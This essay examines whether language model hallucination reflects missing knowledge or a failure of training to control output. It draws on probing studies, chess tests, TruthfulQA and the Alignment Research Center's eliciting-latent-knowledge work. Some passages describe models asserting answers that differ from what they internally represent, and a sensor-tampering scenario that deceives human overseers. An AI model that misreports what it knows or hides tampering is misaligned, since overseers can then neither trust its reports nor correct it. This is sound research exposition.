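# Whether language model hallucination is a capability deficit or a control failure

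## What hallucination is, and how to tell a deficit from a control failure

A language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that such a program states with confidence, though many researchers prefer the term fabrication.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of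 course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

The letters have at least two real expansions. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) presents the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that maps the variation between many genomes at once. A diagram in the article by Kalai and colleagues shows another, the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot that lacked both facts could still have replied "I don't know" or asked for context. Researchers call either response abstention, and none of the three chatbots abstained.

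Skeptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attribute hallucination to a capability deficit. They think the model lacks the knowledge, the internal picture of the world or the self-assessment it would need to give a better answer. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, see a control failure instead. In their view, the model could have given the true answer or admitted ignorance, but its training led it to do something else.

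### How a chatbot comes to answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

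Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". No term in the product measures whether the text is true. After "PGGB stands for", the model assigns some probability to "PanGenome", some to "Polynomial" and some to the opening words of an admission of ignorance, so abstention competes with the other continuations for probability.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The parameters come to store facts because facts help with prediction. For example, a model that has stored the capital of France predicts sentences about France better. The model has no lookup table of facts, so researchers distinguish encoding, which is storing a fact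 in the parameters, from recall, which is retrieving it when someone asks. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can produce fabrication even from text without errors, so bad data cannot be the only cause.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text of any kind and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and train it toward the replies that human raters prefer, or they reward it automatically when a program can check the result. According to *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), developers also train "reasoning" models on curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, then reward them for correct results in formal domains, such as mathematics, where results can be verified. These models write "thinking" tokens before they answer. The finished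 assistant is called the instruct model, and comparing it with its base model can show what post-training added or damaged.

Before choosing a token, a language model processes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which can contain information that never reaches the output. For instance, the hidden state might differ between a familiar name and an unfamiliar one even when the model answers questions about both in the same assured tone. Researchers with access to the model can look for such differences, and much of the dispute about fabrication depends on what they find.

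### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers first used "hallucination" to describe output from summarization and translation systems that was unfaithful to the source text. With chatbots, it came to mean output that is false about the world. One recent proposal defines it as inaccurate world modeling, which comes close to making the skeptics right by definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Because definitions vary, hallucination rates from different papers often measure different things. The team also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and 4 said their own work had done so.

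A hallucination differs from an ordinary error in being confident. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, a standard that concerns wording, not inner conviction. "It may be some kind of fund, but I'm not sure" would have been a wrong answer to the PGGB question, but it would have warned the reader to check. Most evaluations mark each answer only as right or wrong, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes this marking for treating a confident wrong answer the same as a suitably hesitant one. Misspellings and broken grammar are not hallucinations, because they are not plausible falsehoods.

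A model can also go wrong by copying. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it has correctly learned from a faulty source. Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods in training data cause some hallucinations. But the model seems to have assembled "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from words that often occur together, rather than copied it from a text, and a theory of fabrication has to explain how that happens.

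Lying is harder to separate from hallucination. *HACK* (2025), which sorts hallucinations by what the model knows and how certain it is, adopts a distinction that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021. An answer is untruthful if it is false, whatever the model "believes", and dishonest if it departs from the model's own internal "beliefs". The quotation marks are in the original, and they are needed because nobody has settled what a belief is in a language model. The definition of hallucination concerns only what the model states and how it states it, so a hallucination may be an honest mistake or something close to a lie, and a reader cannot tell which from the text of the answer.

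### A test from a paper about code

What would tell them apart? The most exact proposal comes from work on programming. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, and in an appendix they asked when a bad output shows that a model is badly directed and when it shows only that the model is not good enough. They call a model misaligned if it produces output B in a case where the user would prefer output A, and if two further conditions hold:

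- the model is capable of producing A instead;
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The distinction depends on what "capable" means, and Chen and colleagues define it broadly enough to include latent capacities. A capacity counts if someone can bring it out by rewording the prompt, training the model further on far less data than pretraining used, editing the model's internals directly, or using any other technique that draws on what the model already has and adds nothing new. It also counts if the model can do some other task that requires it.

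Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In some runs the solutions were correct, and in others each contained a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy examples, though its work after the correct ones showed that it could write good code. Instructing it to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions widened as the models grew larger. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned because it continued the pattern in its prompt regardless of what the user wanted.

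Two steps in that argument are weaker than the rest. Chen and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that Codex could easily learn to detect the instruction. They also had to set aside a rival explanation, that the buggy examples were so unusual that they left the model unable to write good code at all. They judged this unlikely because the public code Codex learned from is full of such bugs. They admit in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties", and they offer the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that does not meet them may still have a capacity that nobody has yet brought out.

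For fabrication, B is the invented answer, and A is either the true answer or an abstention. The second condition is often easy to grant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint, a strong open-source model was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to reply only "if you know". In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The instruction made the user's wish very clear, although a strict reading of Chen and colleagues would still require evidence that the model can tell this request from an invitation to guess.

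The first condition requires that the model can abstain when it lacks the answer and respond when it has it. The ability to print "I don't know" is not enough, because every chatbot has it and so every fabrication would meet the condition. To abstain selectively, the model needs an internal state that differs between the two situations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of this research, states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This is the control reading, and it holds only to the extent that the model internally represents its uncertainty.

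Control, in this debate, means getting a model to do what its developer intends. The model need not have intentions of its own or resist anyone. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) describes the contrast in terms of a system that can do a task "but chooses not to", though the test does not require the model to choose anything. In ChatGPT's case, the developer's intention is known. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which puts the reply about PGGB in the lowest rank.

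### Three questions and four cases

The test consists of three questions about any fabricated answer. Has the model stored the true answer in its parameters? Does it have an ignorance signal, meaning an internal or behavioral sign, available before it answers, that it does not know? Does its output follow whichever of these it has? Depending on the replies, the fabrication falls into one of four cases.

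| Case | True answer | What happens | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked gap | Not stored | No ignorance signal; the model fills the gap | Capability deficit |
| Ignored signal | Not stored | An ignorance signal is present; the model answers anyway | Control failure |
| Failed recall | Stored | The answer does not surface when someone asks | Disputed |
| Overridden answer | Stored and available at output | The model gives a different answer | Control failure |

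Suppose GPT-5 had never seen the acronym PGGB in training, but its hidden states looked the same as they do for an acronym it has seen ten thousand times. That would be an unmarked gap. The model would have no basis for abstaining on this question while answering others. Its developer could make it abstain more often on all questions, but it would then also withhold correct answers it could have given. Fixing this would require new knowledge or a better ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, and both are capabilities.

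Now suppose the hidden states did differ between known and unknown acronyms, but the model still answered confidently. The missing fact is still a deficit, but it does not by itself produce a false statement. People lack most facts and do not invent them on request. The model made a false statement because the signal in its hidden states had no effect on its output, and training shapes the link between the two. An unused signal therefore supports the control reading. The boundary between this case and the unmarked gap is blurred, however, because signals vary in strength. If a signal sorts known from unknown acronyms only slightly better than chance, it gives a developer almost nothing to work with, and a fabrication is then nearer to a deficit.

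An overridden answer is the purest case of control failure. Suppose the model had "PanGenome Graph Builder" available at the point of output but produced something else, perhaps because the user had hinted at a different answer or because training had rewarded a certain style of reply. Both of Chen and colleagues' conditions can then be fully met. This kind of hallucination is also the closest to dishonesty, as Evans and colleagues use the term, because the statement differs from the answer the model had available.

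### Failed recall, competence and performance

The problem of knowing an answer but failing to produce it is older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Speakers often make false starts and slips because their memory is limited and their attention wanders. A linguist who took every slip for missing knowledge would describe the language wrongly.

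Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they do expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. The distinction can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he didn't need to speak, this failure is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than a failure to learn spoken English would have been.

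Language models face different obstacles, and Millière and Rathkopf describe three. The first is a demand that the test adds to the skill it is meant to measure. Asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, a model may pick the wrong sentence even though it assigns the correct one a higher probability when researchers measure both directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, therefore suggest that a model's probabilities are the natural place to look for its competence, and its replies to prompts for its performance. The second obstacle is too little computation before the answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. When it had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because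 something was too big, it favored "jars" after a few passes and the correct "glow sticks" after more, with no change to its parameters. The third obstacle is interference, where one mechanism in the network has the solution but another, such as rote memory of earlier examples, gets in the way.

These findings are evidence against inferring from a wrong answer alone that the model lacks the fact, but they don't establish that failed recall is a control failure. There is an argument that it is one. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a model that gives the true answer after a rewording was capable of it all along, so its earlier falsehood meets the first condition. A skeptic can fairly reply that a model doesn't know a fact if it can state it under one wording but not another, because using information reliably is part of having it. Chen and colleagues' own worry about unusual inputs supports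 this reply, since an unusual wording may leave the model unable to answer at that moment.

Neither side seems to mention the easier comparison to a person with a name on the tip of their tongue, who is neither ignorant nor disobedient.

A person who can't recall a name they know can still notice the failure and say so. A model can also carry a signal that recall has failed, so these cases can be classified by checking for that signal. If the signal was present and the model answered confidently anyway, the fabrication is a control failure. If it was absent, the model had a deficit in self-assessment, whether or not its parameters contained the answer.

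Kim and colleagues offer a practical way to find stored answers using only a model's outputs. They vary the question's wording, the instructions and the sampling settings, without adding hints. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If no variant produces the right answer or an expression of doubt, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels.

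Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's parameters may contain an answer that none of the wordings they tried elicits. Another wording could therefore turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on what the model cannot reach. The procedure also leaves out some possible cases of the ignored signal. If no variant yields the right answer but at least one yields an admission of doubt, Kim and colleagues classify the question as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination, even if the reply to the original wording was confident and false. Such replies are among the most interesting for the control reading, provided that the doubt is selective. If a model answers "I don't know" to everything once someone invites it to, it is only complying with the prompt, and its answers are not evidence of a signal.

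The pangenome software PGGB appeared in *A draft human pangenome reference* in May 2023, two and a half years before the three chatbots gave their answers, so their training text may well have contained it. Kalai and colleagues print one reply from each chatbot. A single reply is consistent with all four cases, and to begin ruling any of them out, researchers would need to ask the question repeatedly in other wordings or examine the hidden states.

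## The argument that models fabricate because they lack world models

Gary Marcus would explain all three replies about PGGB the same way. He thinks a language model has no world model, meaning an internal record of the things in some part of the world and how they relate, so it has nothing to check a sentence against. He argued this at length in a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*.

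### Marcus's argument

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of some set of entities. For example, an ant that wanders from its nest keeps a running estimate of its position, so it can walk straight home. A video game tracks where each character is and what the player is carrying. Alan Turing's 1949 chess program updated its record of the board after every move. A world model can be incomplete and partly wrong, but Marcus insists that it be trustworthy.

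Marcus claims that language models have no such world model. A programmer can open a database and find the entry for a given person, but nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it has learned about that person, or to the procedure that revises it. Developers accepted this because they hoped that such structure would emerge from statistics on vast amounts of text. Marcus thinks it has not. He finds only one attempt to recover a world model from a trained network solid, the one for the board game Othello, and he calls even that world model "alleged".

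He writes that a language model instead has "a bunch of bits of text that it stochastically reconstructs", meaning that it reassembles fragments partly by chance. He concludes that this is why models hallucinate, and that they wouldn't need to if they had reliable access to the relevant databases.

The comparison with databases is stronger than it first looks because a database not only holds true entries but also returns nothing when asked for an entry it lacks. A failed lookup is therefore a perfect signal of ignorance. A language model can always produce some continuation, so it does not automatically stop when it lacks knowledge. Marcus doesn't spell this out, but this difference makes his argument one about self-assessment as well as knowledge. It would suggest that models have no signal marking the gaps in their knowledge. A network could still learn a signal that works like a failed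 lookup, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Harry Shearer, an illegal queen move and invented books

Marcus's favorite example is his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor and comedian whom ChatGPT described as British. Shearer was born in Los Angeles, as his Wikipedia entry says, and thousands of web pages discuss him. Marcus reports that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American another, depending on small details of context. He takes this inconsistency as proof that the model has no stable record of Shearer.

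If another wording corrects the error, that is also a sign that the model has stored the right answer. Kim and colleagues would call such an error a semantic illusion, and it belongs with failed recall, which both sides claim as support for their view. A footnote in Marcus's own essay also supports this reading. It cites Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode small sets of simple propositions faithfully but do not decode them faithfully. On that account, the error arises when the model turns what it has stored into output. Marcus suspects that encoding also fails once the propositions become numerous and complex, but he offers this as an intuition.

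Marcus's chess examples are better evidence. ChatGPT correctly answered that a queen can't jump over a knight and explained why, but then tried to make that jump in a game that a reader sent to Marcus. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn, even though moving the pawn would have exposed o3's king to the black queen. Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, got o3 to attempt illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

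Marcus attributes the pattern to memorization. Books and databases cover chess openings so thoroughly that a model can continue them from statistics alone. By the middle of a game, most positions are new, and a model that keeps no record of the board cannot determine which moves are legal. Chess suits his argument because the model can recite the rule and still breaks it, so storing more facts about chess would not obviously help.

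The last example is a summer reading list, printed by the *Chicago Sun-Times* in 2025, that paired real authors with made-up titles. Marcus says a proper system would have a model linking authors to their books, easily obtained from the Library of Congress or Amazon. He puts the invented court cases in lawyers' briefs in the same class. A lookup would have prevented these errors. But we can't tell from the list whether the model had any internal sign that it had invented the titles. If it did, it could have returned a shorter list.

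### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Marcus had drawn the same conclusion from much weaker models. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would soon disappear, because later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but attributed the gains to larger collections of word sequences. He saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. He offered to bet that he and his co-author Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

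Alexander and Marcus disagreed about what a world model is. Alexander thought that people have world models only in the sense that they have utility functions, because their messy habits of thought approximate a tidy formalism when they work well. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but children, dreamers and distracted adults all make absurd mistakes, and nobody infers that they can't model the world. Alexander suggested that pattern-matching might become world modeling when a network gets large enough, though he put himself "close to 50-50" on that.

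Marcus's position has hardly changed. In December 2025 he argued on Marketplace, an American radio program, that AI needs systems in which people program some of the rules of the world directly. The models have changed a great deal in the meantime, and this exposes a weakness in arguing from lists of errors. Marcus can say that a new model lacks a world model if it still makes the errors, and that it has seen more text if it stops making them. A better test would examine the model's internals or use problems that no amount of text could have covered.

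### Meaning, bullshit and compounding errors

Several other skeptics make arguments that resemble Marcus's but identify a different fault. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they take to be the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people at either end. The imitation works until one of them, chased by a bear, asks for help making a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered the things the words refer to, so it has no useful advice to give. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a model doesn't understand even its true statements. That is a reason not to treat fluency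 as evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't predict which statements will be false.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care what is true. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that the program tries to describe the world and misperceives it, when it only produces text that looks right. Their complaint is about what the system aims at. A well-informed speaker can also be a bullshitter, so their diagnosis is compatible with a control failure, even though people often group them with Marcus.

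Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, offers a mathematical argument. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that an answer never recovers once it has left. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Reasoning models undermine both assumptions because they can notice a mistake in their thinking tokens and go back. In the chess experiments below, GPT-5 does much better when it can write thousands of extra tokens before answering, whereas it would do worse if long outputs always drifted away from the truth.

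### Hallucination defined as inaccurate world modeling

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate internal world modeling that a user can observe in the output. Under this definition, a summarizer that contradicts its source and a chatbot that names the wrong prizewinner make the same kind of error relative to different worlds.

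The formal version starts from a reference world model W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H the set of possible interaction histories, such as instructions and dialogue, and R the rules that determine which combinations are allowed. A view function V picks out the part of W that matters for an input x. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when two disagree, for instance that a supplied document overrides the model's memory. A truth function T then labels any claim c as true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, the definition reads:

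y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false

Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, names Haruki Murakami, "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". Jon Fosse won that prize, so the answer counts as a hallucination even though its claim about the themes of Murakami's novels is true.

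This procedure compares the model's output with W, an outside standard that can be a database, a simulator or a single document. It doesn't examine the inside of the model. A false claim shows that the output conflicts with W, and "inaccurate internal world modeling" is an interpretation of that conflict. The definition therefore isn't evidence that language models lack world models.

The formula also conflicts with how Liu and colleagues describe it. They separate errors of world modeling from incentive errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to produce confident answers anyway, and they count only the first kind as hallucination. But the formula considers only whether a claim is false. If a model fabricates an answer despite a signal that it is uncertain, the result is a hallucination under the formula but an incentive error under the surrounding text. Elsewhere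 they accept that a model "could have an excellent latent world model and still hallucinate" by being overconfident, and that a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

They reply directly to researchers who treat hallucination as a problem of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. An agent operating a web page might have an internal picture of the page that leaves out the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will report that it doesn't know how to finish the task. It asserts nothing false, but it still fails the task because its picture is incomplete. This is a good argument for better world models, but in making it they concede that an agent can stop hallucinating without a better world model.

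The same gap runs through Marcus's essay, which needs a further premise to get from a missing or faulty record to a false answer.

### Othello boards and a map of Manhattan

Because nobody can point to an explicit data structure, Marcus concludes that no world model exists. The Othello research he mentions is the best test of that inference. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it a board or the rules. After the model had trained on 20 million computer-generated games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorized games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

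They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the hidden states, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the hidden states to flip a piece. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. The network therefore represented the board, updated that representation with each move and used it to predict moves, though no programmer could have found it by reading the parameters.

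Marcus wrote that he knew of no such success in more complicated games, but Karvonen had published one for chess in 2024, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. A model with only 50 million parameters learned from transcripts of human games to make legal moves 99.8% of the time, and probes recovered the contents of about 99% of the squares. These results also count against the strongest reading of Bender and Koller, because a system trained only on the names of moves worked out the layout of the pieces. The findings apply only partly to facts about people, because a list of moves fully determines the position on the board, while no amount of reasoning from other text will establish where Harry Shearer was born.

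A model can pass all these tests and still have a world model that breaks easily. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models proposed legal turns almost every time and usually found valid routes between new pairs of points, and the usual diagnostics suggested that they had learned the map. The researchers then tested whether two routes ending at the same intersection left the same onward journeys open, and found that in the models' output they often did not. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over the top of others.

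The faulty map did little harm until the researchers closed 1% of the streets, which cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes handled detours better than models trained on efficient ones, probably because the random routes covered more of the city. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* sums up this line of research as showing that even the best large language models form no true model of the world. That conclusion goes beyond the street-map experiment, because its models were trained only on directions.

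Chess models have similar weak points. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports attacks on chess-trained networks using move sequences chosen to provoke illegal predictions. Networks built on the newer LLaMA design were even less sound than those built on GPT-2. They also learned a bias toward sequences 150 moves long, a length unrelated to the rules. Networks trained to match a probability distribution learned the rules better than those trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

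An unreliable world model is still a world model, so Marcus's claim that language models "never induce proper worlds of anything" is too strong unless "proper" excludes unreliable ones. He can fairly answer that his definition requires stability, and that a map that fails when 1% of the streets close isn't stable. But stability comes in degrees. In slides for a talk on AI, Marcus credits people with "imperfect but reasonably reliable world models", so the dispute becomes how reliable language models are, and where.

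### How recent models play chess

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) measured this for general-purpose chatbots, using 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Unfamiliar positions came from ten random moves by each side. The third kind had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random on the board. Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting except where noted.

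| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0 | 79.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 28.0 |

The GPT-5 figures are for moves written as pairs of squares and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little. Marcus's account predicts the fall from left to right. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the rules are identical in every position. A person who has learned them should play more slowly in an unfamiliar position but still make legal moves.

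Two details qualify the result. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and most of the illegal moves came in positions with check. When the player was not in check, the share of legal moves still fell, but by less. Claude's score is also lower because 40% of its replies on scattered boards hit a length limit, usually before it had named a move. Without those replies, about 46% of its moves on scattered boards were legal. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

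The two rows for GPT-5 matter most for the question of capability. The model's rate of legal moves on scattered boards rose from 35% to 87.6% when it could reason first, using about 17,000 tokens per position. By the broad standard of Chen and colleagues, which includes latent capacities, most of the illegal moves at minimal effort were not failures of capability, though the 12.4% of moves that were still illegal with reasoning may have been.

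In ordinary games, newer models rarely attempt illegal moves, though they still do so more often than experienced people. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent leaderboard, records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.5% over 61 games, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 98.2% over 11. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.8% over 13 games at medium effort. If errors were independent, a model with a rate of 98.2% would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt only about half the time.

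These scores also don't cover everything in Marcus's definition. ChessBenchLLM shows the model the current board and the game history before every move. The model has to apply the rules, but it doesn't have to keep track of the position, and Marcus says models lack this persistent tracking. This may be why o3 made legal first attempts 99.2% of the time on the leaderboard, although it made an illegal move within six moves when Acher tested it.

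GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old model on the same leaderboard, is harder for Marcus to explain. OpenAI released it in September 2023 to continue text rather than to chat. Over 118 games, its first attempt at a move was legal 99.6% of the time, without any reasoning, compared with 47.8% for the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that text prediction alone can teach a model to play legal chess, and that a chatbot's illegal moves may partly reflect what developers did to the model afterwards. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published how the two models' training differed.

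None of these chess tests rewards a model for admitting that it has lost track of the position. Pleiss and colleagues' prompt counts any reply without a legal move as a failed attempt, and on the leaderboard a second illegal move forfeits the game. An illegal move is therefore evidence about how well the model represents the board, but it doesn't show whether the model had any sign that it was guessing.

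## The argument that models are trained to sound right, whatever they represent

Many alignment researchers think a model's answers are a poor guide to what it represents. Training rewards text that resembles human writing or that graders score highly. True answers often do well by these measures, but so do false answers that look right. On this view, a chatbot that calls Harry Shearer British may have a good internal record of Shearer, a bad one or none, and the error alone doesn't show which.

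### Medical advice from GPT-3

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the argument in March 2021. GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments. With some prompts, it seemed able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, but by default it wrote like one of those strangers. Cotra regarded this gap as an alignment problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, commented on her draft that nobody knew where GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make it use that knowledge.

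Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a model that could outperform one group at a task, such as laypeople, but not another, such as doctors. They then try to get the laypeople to train the model to the doctors' standard without the doctors' help. If this works, much of the expertise must have come from the model. In the discussion that followed, Cotra said the aim was to find tasks where poor performance is mostly due to misalignment rather than a lack of capability, though she granted that both terms are fuzzy.

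Chen and colleagues tried to make them less so with the test they published that July. They said they were interested in problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found such a problem in answers to factual questions. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better text predictor would make fewer such errors. But people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a better text predictor may be more likely to repeat the claim. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability given the model's training text.

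TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common false answers, including whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

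Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so models might have failed the remaining ones because of a weakness unrelated to imitation, such as trouble with odd phrasing. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these versions. The trend on the original questions also appeared in a family of models that they had not used to select the questions. Imitation is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the errors.

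This is good evidence that pretraining can favor a falsehood but weaker evidence about fabrication, because "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth," unlike the mirror superstition, apparently isn't copied from something people say. The results also don't establish that GPT-3 had the true answers. Changing the prompt made it more or less truthful but had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was 21% with the best prompt. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so the gain in truthfulness seems to have come from noncommittal replies rather than from facts the model had but didn't otherwise output. They note that the state of research on model internals would make it hard to determine whether a model really "knows" an answer.

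### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how a developer could train a model to report something it represents but leaves out of its answers. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planner that chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked good whatever had happened. The model would represent the tampering in order to predict the footage, but people watching the footage would not see it.

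Asking the model questions and rewarding correct answers may not fix this, because two different systems could earn full marks. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Both give the same answers whenever the people giving the rewards can tell what happened, so the rewards can't favor either system. Their answers differ when the evidence misleads people. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

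*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behavior is certain to produce an honest model, meaning one that accurately reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can reward correct answers about these measurements, but they can't directly check answers about sunshine, which the reports don't record. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training would fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals.

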